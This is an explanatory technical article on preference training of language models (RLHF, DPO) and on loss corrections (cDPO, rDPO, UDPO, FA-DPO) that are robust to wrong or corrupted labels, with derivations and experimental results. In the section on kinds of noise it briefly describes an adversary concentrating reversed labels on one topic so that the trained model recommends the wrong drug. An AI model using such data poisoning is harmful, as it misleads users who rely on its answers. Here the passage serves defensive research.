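# Preference training with provable robustness to noisy or corrupted labels

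## How preference training works and what a robustness guarantee promises

Preference training is a late stage of language model training in which the model learns from comparisons between responses. A developer collects prompts, samples two responses to each, and asks a person or another model which is better. Each answer yields a preference pair: a prompt x, a labelled winner y_w and a labelled loser y_l. This stage shapes much of how chat assistants behave, including what they refuse and how long their responses are. Some labels are wrong because an annotator misread a response, two annotators wanted different things, or someone planted false labels to influence the result. Since 2024, researchers have published several training methods with proven limits on the damage that a given kind of wrong label can do. The value of such a guarantee depends on which kind of wrong label it covers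 and how a label affects the model during training.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

A language model assigns a probability π(y|x) to each possible response y to a prompt x. In reinforcement learning terms, this makes the model a policy. Preference training starts with a model that has already learnt to follow instructions from written examples. A frozen copy of this model, the reference policy π_ref, serves as a fixed baseline for comparison throughout training.

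A label records only which of two responses the labeller preferred. To turn these labels into a reward that a policy can maximise, most methods use the Bradley–Terry model (1952). In this model, every response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and the probability that a labeller prefers y₁ to y₂ is σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. The response with the higher reward is preferred 73% of the time if the rewards differ by 1 and 95% of the time if they differ by 3. If the rewards are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the difference between rewards.

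The older route from here is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it has two steps. First the developer trains a reward model r̂, usually a copy of the language model that outputs a single number, to minimise −log σ(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l)) over the dataset. Then a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to maximise

average of r̂(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses is from the reference policy's, and β sets the strength of the penalty on that difference. Without the penalty, the policy tends to drift towards text on which the reward model was never accurate, or to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The procedure works, but it requires several large models at once and constant sampling from the policy.

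Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, rests on the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution for any reward r:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The best policy, in other words, is the reference policy with each response scaled up or down according to its reward. Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. It runs over every possible response, so nobody can compute it. But the equation also works backwards. Solving it for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x), and the awkward last term depends on the prompt alone. Since the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, that term cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing but the two policies:

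loss = −log σ(m), where m = β × ( log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ).

The margin m measures how much more the policy favours the labelled winner over the labelled loser than the reference policy does. DPO trains the policy like any classifier, to make margins large on a dataset the developer collected beforehand.

### Why a reversed label pulls hardest

Each training step on a pair raises the probability of the labelled winner and lowers that of the labelled loser. The size of the update is proportional to the gradient weight σ(−m), which is close to 1 when the policy ranks the pair the opposite way from the label and close to 0 when its ranking matches the label by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues considered this weighting important because, in their experiments, a version without it could cause the model to degenerate.

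The rule is sensible on clean data, because the policy can still learn from a pair it gets wrong. When some labels are reversed, however, the rule tends to give those pairs more weight than correct ones as training proceeds. At the start of training the policy equals the reference policy, so every margin is zero and every pair has weight 0.5, whether its label is right or wrong. Suppose the policy then learns from many similar pairs to favour accurate answers over inaccurate ones, with a margin of 3. (With β at 0.1, that is a difference of 30 in log-probability ratios, or about 0.1 per token for a 300-token response.) A correctly labelled pair of this sort now has weight σ(−3), about 0.05. If its label is reversed, the margin becomes −3 and the weight about 0.95, so one reversed pair has about as much weight as twenty correct ones. At a margin of 5 the ratio is nearly 150.

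Collecting more data of the same quality does not fix this. If one in ten labels on such pairs is reversed, nine weak pulls in the right direction balance one strong pull in the wrong direction when e^m = 9, which is a margin m of about 2.2 however many pairs the dataset contains. Clean labels that always favoured the accurate answer would have pushed the margin higher. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) showed in *Provably Robust DPO* that a corrected loss can remove this bias on average when the developer knows the rate of reversals.

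### The kinds of noise, from mild to severe

A guarantee against one kind of wrong label often does not cover another, so the definitions matter. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a labeller picks the lower-reward response 27% of the time when the rewards differ by 1, and the DPO loss already allows for this. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) distinguish this kind of randomness from label errors. They call a dataset uncertain when labels follow the logistic curve but with the reward difference divided by some factor, so that a larger factor brings choices closer to a coin toss, and mislabelled when some process reverses each clean label with a fixed probability.

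That fixed probability is the flip rate ε. Random flips at a single rate are the mildest noise in the theory. The wrong labels are spread evenly over the data, and ε alone describes the noise. Chowdhury and colleagues assume ε is below one half, since at one half the labels carry no information. Under this assumption, correct labels can be expected to outnumber wrong ones on every subject.

Label flips are harder to handle when their rate depends on the pair or on the person labeling it. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, let the error probability vary with the text, reasoning that complex or ambiguous prompts draw more disagreement. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, give each annotator a separate reliability. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*,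 estimate a table of error probabilities for each annotator, which can distinguish a careless worker from one who calls everything a tie. This kind of noise is dangerous because an average error rate hides it. A dataset with 20% wrong labels overall may have 60% wrong on some technical subject that few annotators understand, so training on that subject would favor the wrong answer.

An adversary can concentrate the wrong labels on one topic. The adversarial model makes no assumption about the probability of an error; an opponent sees all the pairs and then alters a fraction c of them however it likes. Take 1,000 pairs, of which 50 concern one medicine. Random flips at ε = 0.05 reverse about 50 labels in total, two or three of them on the medicine. An adversary with c = 0.05 can reverse all 50 labels on the medicine and leave the rest correct. Both datasets contain about 50 wrong labels, but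 only the second leads the trained model to recommend the wrong drug.

The last and broadest kind is a shift in the data distribution, where the labels may be correct but the training pairs differ from the data the model later handles. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists this shift among the common sources of preference-data error and gives the example of a trained policy that produces unusual outputs no annotator compared. Theorists look for a policy that does well on the worst distribution within a chosen distance of the training data. Prompts and responses may change as well as labels, and the severity of the problem depends on the chosen distance.

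### When there is no right label

Flip rates and corrupted shares assume that each pair has a correct label, which is doubtful for much preference data. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual annotations behind two public datasets and found disagreement beyond ties and slight leanings on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They read samples of these pairs and sorted them by cause, allowing several causes per pair. Differences over length contributed to 38% of the sampled MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, while factual errors and broken outputs contributed to 14% and 24%. Most of the rest came from underspecified prompts, formatting, taste, or views on when a model should refuse.

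Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, did similar work on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset. Some of its labels are plain mistakes. In one example, a user asks for date ideas besides board games, and the annotator chose a response that kept talking about board games. But when the researchers' own annotators disagreed, the usual causes were different thresholds for the same criterion (37%), different criteria (29%) and subjective questions (28%). They also found pairs in which both responses were harmful or useless. The original interface had no option for that, so the annotator had to pick one, and the resulting label is neither an error nor a preference.

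Even a single person may not have a stable view. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared the scores one annotator gave to two near-identical items, and counted a gap of at least 15 points on a 100-point scale as an inconsistency. They found inconsistencies in 20% of such cases in the PRISM dataset and 36% in PluriHarms. One annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. More troubling for the mathematics, the less consistent annotators in PluriHarms leaned in one direction, a pattern that symmetric random flips would not produce. They rated content as less harmful, by 13 points on average, and removing them reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

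Robust training can exaggerate a majority preference when it treats sincere disagreement as label error. Suppose 60 readers in 100 sincerely prefer the shorter of two answers. Plain DPO can represent this as a 60% preference. A method that assumes 30% of the labels were randomly flipped will instead estimate the true preference at 75%, because flipping 30% of the labels would reduce a 75% preference to 60%. Standard practice also exaggerates majorities. Huang and colleagues point out that developers usually reduce several votes to one label, so DPO trains on a 3-to-2 result exactly as it trains on a 5-to-0 result.

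### How noisy real datasets are

Papers in this field most readily quote a noise rate of 20 to 40%, which comes from *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024). Cao and colleagues, for example, repeat it as the share of pairs that may be corrupted or inconsistent. Gao and colleagues compiled the figure from earlier papers and did not measure it themselves. Most rows of their table concern AI judges and reward models rather than people. The one row on human labels lists 19 to 37% for the MT-Bench benchmark, noise that they attribute to crowd workers.

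That row comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which reported that two human labellers agreed on 81% of votes when ties were excluded and 63% when they were included. The 19% and 37% in the row are the corresponding disagreement rates. The labellers were mostly graduate students, whom the study classed as experts. Nobody had checked their votes against a correct answer, so the figures measure only how often two people disagree. Even if every disagreement were a mistake, the disagreement rate would overstate each labeller's error rate. Two labellers who each err independently with probability e disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), so 19% disagreement corresponds to an error rate of about 11% each.

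Gao and colleagues measured the effect of noise that they injected themselves. They trained a large reward model and treated its preferences as the correct labels. They then had a language model of 770 million parameters write responses for summarisation and dialogue, labelled the pairs with a controlled share of errors, and ran DPO. They measured the win rate, defined here as the share of prompts on which the large reward model scored the trained model above its starting point. Up to 30% noise, each additional ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, ten more points of noise lowered it by 20 to 30. With 45% of labels wrong, training still helped slightly. Raising β to keep the policy closer to the reference policy did not help in general and sometimes made results worse. The model is tiny by current standards, but the win rate fell slowly at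 first and then steeply, which gives a reason why developers can use mediocre labels for a long time without noticing.

Measurements of label noise from 2025 and 2026 differ widely, largely because they count different things. *RLTHF* (2025) describes training a reward model on all the human labels in a dataset and then counting the labels that contradict it, which came to 25% in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR, a collection of summaries of Reddit posts. Reversing those labels before DPO raised the win rate on both datasets, which suggests that the reversals corrected more labels than they corrupted. The gain may also have come from erasing minority tastes, which would leave a more uniform signal to learn.

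Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab, a program that flags labels at odds with a classifier's predictions, on five datasets. It flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% of HelpSteer, 6.1% of UltraFeedback, 39.0% of HH-RLHF and 47.8% of SHP. The two high figures are doubtful. The study scores responses one at a time, and its 321,600 samples from HH-RLHF are about twice the number of training pairs in that dataset. The classifier therefore apparently had to predict whether a response had won from that response alone, which is hard even with perfect labels.

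Studies with several annotators per item are more informative about people. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports 5,651 comparisons of long research reports, each labelled by three experts. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of comparisons. Agreement was higher on law and science than on the arts. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) compared two experts with two crowd workers on every item in MultiPref. The two experts gave different labels on 50.1% of items, ties included. On the 2,885 items where each group was unanimous, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Jha treats 9.2% as a floor because requiring unanimity selects the easier items.

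None of these numbers is a flip rate as the theory defines it, and it is hard to see how one could be measured directly. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a benchmark of methods for cleaning preference data, states that preference labels have no ground truth for correctness, so it scores each method by the quality of the resulting model. A method whose guarantee requires knowing the flip rate ε must therefore rely on a guess or on tuning against validation data with the same defects.

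### What "provable" means

A robustness guarantee is a theorem that the trained policy's error is, with high probability, at most a stated amount, provided that the noise is of a stated kind and the policy and data meet certain conditions. Papers define error differently. The most useful measure is the suboptimality gap, the expected true reward of the best policy minus that of the trained policy, because it reflects the quality of what the model writes. Many proofs first bound the parameter error, the distance between the trained parameters and the ideal ones, because it is easier to bound.

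Parameter error is only meaningful if ideal parameters exist and the data can identify them. To ensure this, most of the theorems assume a log-linear policy, in which π(y|x) is proportional to exp(θ·φ(x, y)), where φ(x, y) is a list of d fixed features of the prompt and response, and θ is a list of d adjustable weights. The margin then becomes β(θ − θ_ref)·(φ(x, y_w) − φ(x, y_l)), and DPO becomes logistic regression on feature differences, which statisticians have understood for decades. Chowdhury and colleagues note that removing a language model's last layer gives such features. The theorem then describes a model in which only the last layer is trained. Real preference training usually changes the earlier layers too, so the features change while θ is being fitted, and the proof no longer applies as written.

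The step from parameter error to the suboptimality gap needs coverage, a condition on how well the collected responses represent those that a good policy would give. If no pair in the data contrasts a cautious answer with a reckless one, the labels give no information about the weight on caution, and the trained policy's weight may be badly wrong even if the policy fits every pair perfectly. In the log-linear setting, a common form of the condition requires feature differences in the data to vary by at least some minimum amount in every direction. The proof then multiplies the parameter error by a factor that grows as coverage gets worse. Coverage depends on the prompts and responses, so correcting labels does not improve it.

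These bounds are typically proportional to √(d/n) times a factor that grows with the noise, where n is the number of pairs, so quadrupling the data halves the bound. With d = 4,096, the width of the last layer in some Llama models, and 60,000 pairs, √(d/n) is about 0.26, which must still be multiplied by constants that the papers seldom compute. A developer can use such a result to see how the error scales with noise and data, but not to predict how good a particular model will be or to establish that plain DPO would have done worse on the same dataset. Guarantees against an adversary are weaker still, because part of the error generally depends on c and remains however large the dataset grows.

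Im and Li prove a different type of guarantee, which applies to ordinary losses, including DPO. They bound the probability that the trained model misranks a new pair. They assume single-token responses, prompts whose internal representations form two clusters on a sphere, and training that stops after a limited number of steps. If the clusters are tight and far enough apart, the probability of misranking stays near zero until ε comes close to one half. This is compatible with the bias described earlier. Reversing one label in ten reduced the margin to 2.2 but left its sign correct, and ranking depends only on the sign. The reward of what the policy writes also depends on the margin's size, so a good ranking bound does not by itself imply a small suboptimality gap.

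### Two procedures that both go by "iterative"

Several robust methods are called iterative, but the term covers two procedures with different strengths. In alternating training, the method makes repeated passes over a fixed dataset and reassesses the labels between or during passes. For example, Cao and colleagues use the current model and each annotator's record to estimate how likely each label is to be right, train with those estimates as weights, and then estimate again. This can reduce the effect of wrong labels, but it cannot supply comparisons that nobody collected, so coverage stays the same. The model being trained also helps determine which labels to trust, so if it has already learned a systematic error, it may discount the labels that would have corrected it.

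Training in rounds means sampling new responses from the current model, getting them labeled, training on the result and repeating. Plain DPO uses a fixed dataset, which becomes less representative of the policy's outputs as the policy moves away from the model that generated the responses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends repeated data collection to correct this shift. New responses can improve coverage of what the policy now produces. But each round also adds more wrong labels, and if these skew the policy, the skewed policy generates the next round's responses. The proofs also have to change, because theorems about a fixed dataset usually treat the pairs as independent draws, and in later rounds the pairs depend on all earlier labels.

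## rDPO: correcting the loss for a known rate of flipped labels

A developer who knows the flip rate ε can calculate how much random flips distort the average DPO loss and subtract that distortion. Chowdhury and colleagues do this in rDPO (robust DPO), where the loss is the only part of the training procedure that changes. Their error bound for rDPO includes plain DPO on clean labels as the case ε = 0, and they believe it is the first such bound for any practical preference optimization method.

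### Conservative DPO counts the noise twice

An earlier remedy came from Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, in a 2023 note. Conservative DPO, or cDPO, adapts label smoothing, a technique from classification that trains a model towards a nearly certain answer in place of a certain one. Write L(w,l) = −log σ(m) for the DPO loss on a pair as labelled, and L(l,w) = −log σ(−m) for the loss on the same pair with winner and loser swapped. Then

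cDPO loss = (1 − ε) L(w,l) + ε L(l,w).

The two losses differ by the margin m, because −log σ(−m) = −log σ(m) + m. The cDPO loss therefore simplifies to L(w,l) + εm, which is the DPO loss plus a penalty on the margin. This penalty reduces the gradient weight from σ(−m) to σ(−m) − ε. The weight reaches zero at m = log((1 − ε)/ε), about 2.2 for ε = 0.1, and beyond that point cDPO pushes the margin back down.

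This restrains an overconfident model, but it does not undo the flips. Suppose clean labels would always favour the better response, and a share ε of them is reversed. Plain DPO then already stops at a margin of 2.2 when ε = 0.1, as the previous section showed. cDPO smooths these noisy labels by the same ε, so it adds the noise a second time. Averaged over the flips, the better response gets weight (1 − ε)² + ε² and the worse one gets 2ε(1 − ε). This equals plain DPO's average loss at a flip rate of 2ε(1 − ε), which is 18% when the true rate is 10% and 48% when it is 40%. In the second case the best margin is only 0.08, so the model still ranks the pair correctly but barely prefers the better response.

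### A loss that is right on average

Chowdhury and colleagues wanted a loss ℓ that can be computed from noisy labels and that equals the clean DPO loss on average. A noisy label matches the clean one with probability 1 − ε and reverses it with probability ε, so ℓ has to satisfy two equations, one for each order of the responses:

(1 − ε) ℓ(w,l) + ε ℓ(l,w) = L(w,l)

(1 − ε) ℓ(l,w) + ε ℓ(w,l) = L(l,w)

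Multiplying the first by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtracting, eliminates ℓ(l,w). What remains is the rDPO loss:

ℓ(w,l) = [(1 − ε) L(w,l) − ε L(l,w)] / (1 − 2ε).

The check takes three lines. If the clean label is (w,l), the average over random flips is

(1 − ε) × [(1 − ε) L(w,l) − ε L(l,w)] / (1 − 2ε) + ε × [(1 − ε) L(l,w) − ε L(w,l)] / (1 − 2ε)

= [(1 − ε)² − ε²] × L(w,l) / (1 − 2ε), since the L(l,w) terms cancel,

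= L(w,l), since (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε.

The same correction works for training a reward model and for other pairwise losses, such as the hinge and squared losses, because it does not depend on the logistic function or the kind of network.

The rDPO loss equals the clean DPO loss on average, but it is much noisier on each pair. Suppose ε = 0.4 and the policy correctly favours the better response by a margin of 3. The clean DPO loss is 0.05. The rDPO loss is −5.95 if the label is correct and 9.05 if it is reversed, so its average is 0.6 × (−5.95) + 0.4 × 9.05 = 0.05. A developer needs many pairs for such large swings to cancel.

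### The error bound and the price in data

For a log-linear policy, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the distance between the trained weights and the ideal ones is at most of the order

1 / (γβ(1 − 2ε)) × √(d/n).

This distance is measured along the directions in which the data vary. Here d is the number of weights, n is the number of pairs, and γ is the smallest slope that the logistic function can have on any pair under the assumptions. A second theorem multiplies the distance by the largest possible reward and by √(κ/2) to get a suboptimality gap. The number κ measures coverage by comparing how much the features can vary under any policy in the class with how much they vary under the reference policy in its least varied direction.

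Noise affects the error bound only through the factor 1/(1 − 2ε). Because the bound shrinks with the square root of n, keeping it constant takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as with clean labels. That is about 1.6 times as many at ε = 0.1 and 25 times as many at ε = 0.4. A developer who would need 60,000 clean pairs would need about 94,000 at the lower rate and 1.5 million at the higher one. The steep rise makes sense, because ten labels at ε = 0.4 contain on average six correct and four wrong, only two more correct than wrong. These are ratios between upper bounds, though, and Zhou and colleagues later proved a sharper rate.

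The guarantee assumes that the flip rate ε is known. Chowdhury and colleagues recommend choosing ε by cross-validation, but the proof treats ε as fixed and does not cover that choice. The guarantee also requires that ε be below one half and that flips be independent of the pair's content.

The second condition is coverage, without which κ is infinite. If the features in the sample do not cover every direction, the bound gains a term that shrinks only as n^(−1/4), so halving that term takes sixteen times as much data.

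The policy must also be log-linear, with weights no larger than some constant B. The first theorem does cover neural networks, but its error bound then has an extra term that depends on the curvature of the network's scores and not on n. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that the bound for a neural policy therefore does not go to zero, however much data the developer collects. The averaging argument from the last section still holds for neural networks.

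γ shrinks exponentially as the limit B grows. With β = 0.1 and response scores of at most 10 in absolute value, γ is about 0.018 and the factor 1/(γβ) is roughly 570. Doubling the limit on the scores makes γ about fifty times smaller.

### A push that never dies away

Since L(l,w) = L(w,l) + m, the rDPO loss also has a short form:

rDPO loss = L(w,l) − m × ε/(1 − 2ε).

rDPO rewards a larger margin, whereas cDPO penalizes it. Its gradient weight is DPO's plus a constant, σ(−m) + ε/(1 − 2ε). The constant is 0.125 at ε = 0.1 and 2 at ε = 0.4. It increases the weight of every pair, including those with reversed labels. This still corrects for the bad labels because correct labels outnumber reversed ones, so the constant adds more weight in the right direction than in the wrong one.

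The table shows the arithmetic for ten similar pairs, one of which has a flipped label, when the policy favours the better response in each pair by a margin of 3.

| Method (ε = 0.1) | Weight of each correct pair | Weight of the reversed pair | Net push towards the better responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.047 | 0.953 | −0.53 |
| cDPO | −0.053 | 0.853 | −1.33 |
| rDPO | 0.172 | 1.078 | +0.47 |

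Ten clean pairs under plain DPO would also give a net push of 10 × 0.047 = 0.47. DPO and cDPO have both passed their stopping points, so they are pulling the margin back.

The constant remains however well the policy fits a pair. At ε = 0.4, it keeps every pair's weight under rDPO from falling below 2, which is twice the largest weight DPO can give. The loss on a single pair also has no lower limit, and widening the margin always reduces it. A network large enough to memorise individual pairs can therefore keep lowering its loss by widening margins in the direction of the labels, even when the labels are wrong.

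Even a log-linear policy's weights can grow without limit during training. If some choice of weights contradicts less than a share ε of the labels, counting each label in proportion to the size of its margin, then scaling up those weights keeps lowering the total loss without limit. Overestimating ε makes this likely. It can also happen with the exact ε, because when the clean labels are nearly certain, the contradicted share in a finite sample will often fall below ε by chance. In the theorem, only the limit B stops the margin from growing. In practice, the number of training steps and the learning rate have to limit it, and the theorem doesn't show how to choose either.

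Chowdhury and colleagues see the larger weights as an advantage. They accept that rDPO moves further in the wrong direction on a reversed pair, but argue that it moves faster in the right direction on average because most labels are correct. At the start of training with ε = 0.4, the average push towards the better response is 0.5 under rDPO, 0.1 under DPO and 0.02 under cDPO. This difference in signal is real, but it makes comparisons after equal numbers of steps harder to interpret.

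### The experiments on film reviews and dialogue

The main experiment used film reviews from IMDb. The policy was gpt2-large, a small model from 2019, which Chowdhury and colleagues first trained to write reviews. They gave it the first 20 tokens of a review and had it write four continuations, which made six pairs per prompt. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, which was higher for more positive text. They kept only pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1 and flipped labels at a rate of ε = 0.4. They then trained on 10,000 pairs and gave rDPO the true flip rate.

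After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.99 for rDPO, 0.88 for DPO and 0.83 for cDPO. DPO on the clean labels also reached 0.99. cDPO finished below plain DPO, which fits the calculation above, in which smoothing turns a 40% flip rate into an effective 48%. DPO's reward fell from 0.93 at step 200 to 0.72 at step 400, then rose to 0.88 by step 600 and stayed there. The reported spreads measure variation between generated reviews, not between repeated training runs, so they cannot show how much of this was due to chance.

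The task suits rDPO unusually well. The policy only has to learn to be positive, and the reward has a ceiling near 1, so a policy that pushes its margins far too high loses no reward. By the theorem, 10,000 pairs at ε = 0.4 are equivalent to about 400 clean ones. If 400 clean pairs are enough to teach a model to write positive reviews, which seems plausible, then matching the clean result here is little evidence that rDPO would work on harder tasks.

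Chowdhury and colleagues also applied the correction to a reward model, then trained the policy against it with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The average reward was 0.94 with the corrected loss, 0.87 with the smoothed loss and 0.78 with the ordinary one, compared with 0.99 on clean labels. Smoothing helped here, which agrees with earlier work on reward models that they cite. One possible reason is that PPO can still learn from a reward model that shrinks the differences between responses, as long as it ranks them correctly, whereas DPO trains the policy directly, so any shrinkage remains in the final policy.

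To test rDPO on natural noise, they used HH-RLHF without adding flips. The true ε is unknown for this dataset, so they tried 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, measured how often each policy agreed with the labels on part of the test set, and kept 0.1. They then had a language model compare each policy's responses with the preferred responses in the dataset. With gpt2-large, the improvement in win rate over the starting model was 24.3% for rDPO, 22.2% for DPO and 18.3% for cDPO. With the larger Llama-2-7b as the policy and GPT-4 as the judge, the improvements were 51.2%, 45.8% and 39.2%, respectively.

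The ranking is the same in both cases, which supports rDPO. But rDPO's setting was chosen from four values, while DPO had no such choice. The labels used to choose it contain the same noise as the training labels, and the best value was the lowest one tried. The result suggests that a mild correction helps on this dataset, but it is not an estimate of the flip rate.

Developers can use both cDPO and rDPO without writing any code. The *TRL documentation* for Hugging Face's open-source training library describes a single smoothing setting, between 0 and 0.5, which is the assumed share of noisy labels for both losses. The user has to supply this number. Hugging Face's current guide, *DPO Trainer*, still lists rDPO under the name "robust".

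### Unbiased DPO: the same correction with bounded weights

A more direct way to use a known flip rate ε is to include the flips in the model and train by maximum likelihood. If the policy's own probability for the labelled winner is σ(m), the probability of seeing that label after random flips is (1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m), and the loss is the negative logarithm of this quantity. When the assumed rate is correct, this loss has its minimum in the same place as the clean DPO loss. Chowdhury and colleagues wrote it down but set it aside as biased, because its average over flips does not equal the clean loss. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) describe the likelihood as exact, cDPO's loss as an upper bound on it, and rDPO's as an unbiased correction.

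Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, arrived at the likelihood by another route and named it unbiased DPO, or UDPO. They first work out how flips distort the policy that DPO would learn, then invert the distortion inside the loss. Up to a constant, the result is

UDPO loss = −log[(e^m + a) / (e^m + 1)], where a = ε/(1 − ε).

When a = 0, this is plain DPO. For any larger a, the loss on one pair stays between 0 and log(1/a), so no single label can dominate. The gradient weight goes to zero both on pairs that the policy fits well and on pairs whose labels it strongly contradicts. It peaks at a margin of ½ log a, which is −1.1 for ε = 0.1. At that ε, a label that the policy contradicts by a margin of 5 has a weight of about 0.05, compared with 0.99 in DPO.

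At any given margin, UDPO and rDPO have the same ratio of a reversed pair's weight to a correct pair's. In the table's example the ratio is 6.2 to 1, and it never exceeds (1 − ε)/ε, which is 9 to 1 here. Unlike in rDPO, the absolute weights in UDPO shrink as margins grow, which removes the runaway push.

Wang and colleagues prove that the loss is classification-calibrated, meaning that a model that minimises it ranks responses as well as any model could. They also prove that, for small errors, the excess ranking error is at most about the square root of twice the excess loss. A loss within 0.005 of the minimum therefore limits the excess ranking error to about 10%. The logistic loss of plain DPO is calibrated too, so calibration does not distinguish the methods. The bound does not include a sample size or a suboptimality gap, and in that respect it is a weaker guarantee than the rDPO theorem.

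The other result concerns a flip rate that the developer has set too high. Wang and colleagues prove that the loss keeps its correct optimum whenever the assumed rate is at least the true one, and conclude that a developer can set a high value and stop worrying. For a rescaled version of the loss they suggest a = 0.8, which amounts to assuming that 44% of labels are flipped. The proof, however, assumes that every true preference is certain, so that the correct optimum is an infinite margin and no amount of overshooting can be wrong. (Under that assumption rDPO has the same property, although Wang and colleagues list its absence as a weakness of rDPO.)

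Where people sincerely disagree, assuming a high flip rate exaggerates the majority's preference. With a = 0.8, the optimal margin is infinite whenever more than 56% of the labels on some kind of pair agree. A model trained with an overestimated flip rate can still identify which response most people prefer, but it may favour that response too strongly.

Wang and colleagues ran broader experiments than those for rDPO. They trained Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-3-1.7B on HH-RLHF and on TL;DR, flipping 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels in addition to any existing noise. They tuned every method's noise settings separately at each level and used GPT-5 to compare the trained models' responses with those of the starting model. With Llama on HH-RLHF, DPO's win rate fell from 85.4% to 69.8% as flips rose from 0% to 40%, while UDPO's fell from 90.8% to 85.6%. Averaged over all six conditions, UDPO's win rate was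 14.5 points higher than DPO's with Llama and 13.5 points higher with Qwen. rDPO was about one point behind UDPO with Llama and five behind with Qwen.

Some of this gain probably has little to do with wrong labels. On TL;DR with no added flips, UDPO scored 86.3% and DPO 72.2%, a gap nearly as large as the one at 40% flips on HH-RLHF. IPO, a squared-loss relative of DPO with no noise correction, scored 86.5% in the same test. IPO's loss targets a fixed margin rather than an ever larger one, so the likelier explanation is that DPO overfit during three passes over the data, and that anything that limits overfitting helps. At 40% flips, IPO dropped to 69.3% but UDPO only to 77.2%, a difference that looks more like an effect of the correction.

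Human annotators also rated UDPO above DPO, but by a narrower margin than GPT-5 did. For Qwen trained on HH-RLHF with 40% flips, three annotators gave UDPO a win rate of 67.6% and DPO 62.6% on 100 prompts. The gap was nine points when GPT-5 judged the same prompts. UDPO also outperformed DPO on a larger model, Qwen-3-14B, trained on UltraFeedback without added flips, by 73.0% to 65.7%.

### Flipping-aware DPO: a separate rate for each pair

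Every method so far applies one error rate to the whole dataset, so the correction is too weak where errors are common and too strong where they are rare. Wang and colleagues argue that UDPO can handle varying rates if the assumed rate is at least as high as the highest rate for any pair, but this requires every rate to be below one half.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, replace the single ε with a rate ε(x) for each pair. Their loss, FA-DPO (flipping-aware DPO), is the same likelihood as UDPO's with this one change:

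FA-DPO loss = −log[(1 − ε(x)) σ(m) + ε(x) σ(−m)].

A small logistic regression predicts ε(x) from the two responses' lengths, their probabilities under the policy, and their implicit DPO rewards. For each quantity, it uses the average of the two values and the absolute difference between them. Swapping the winner and loser leaves these features unchanged, so the regression can learn that labels on certain kinds of pairs are unreliable, but it cannot learn a rule such as "the longer response wins".

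The gradient weight is DPO's weight times (1 − 2ε(x))σ(m) / [(1 − 2ε(x))σ(m) + ε(x)]. When ε(x) = 0, this is plain DPO. When ε(x) = 0.5, the weight is zero and the pair does not affect the gradient. Above 0.5, the weight is negative, so the method trains on the reversed label. For example, a pair with ε(x) = 0.8 at the start of training has a weight of −0.3, where DPO would give it +0.5. A warm-up phase first fits the flip model, and then training alternates between a few batches that update the policy and a few that update the flip model, over a single pass through the data.

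Two theorems support the method. The first assumes that the flip probabilities are right, and shows that the loss on corrupted data then has the same minimiser as the ordinary loss on clean data. The second assumes that the policy already gives the true preference probabilities and that the features are varied enough, and shows that gradient descent on the flip model then converges quickly to the right answer. Neither covers the actual procedure, in which both the flip probabilities and the policy start out wrong. Luo and colleagues make a similar point when they describe FA-DPO as consistent only if its model of the flips is correct.

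The gap matters because the data alone cannot distinguish flipped labels from real differences in preference. If 70% of the labels on some kind of pair favour response A, it could be that everyone prefers A and 30% of the labels were flipped, that 70% of people prefer A and no label is wrong, or even that everyone prefers B and 70% of the labels were flipped. All three explanations give the same likelihood. The form of the two models and the point from which training starts determine which one training favours, and the ablation supports this. On HH Golden, a cleaned-up relative of HH-RLHF, with 20% of labels flipped, the policy ranked 97 to 99% of test pairs correctly after a warm-up and 77 to 85% without one.

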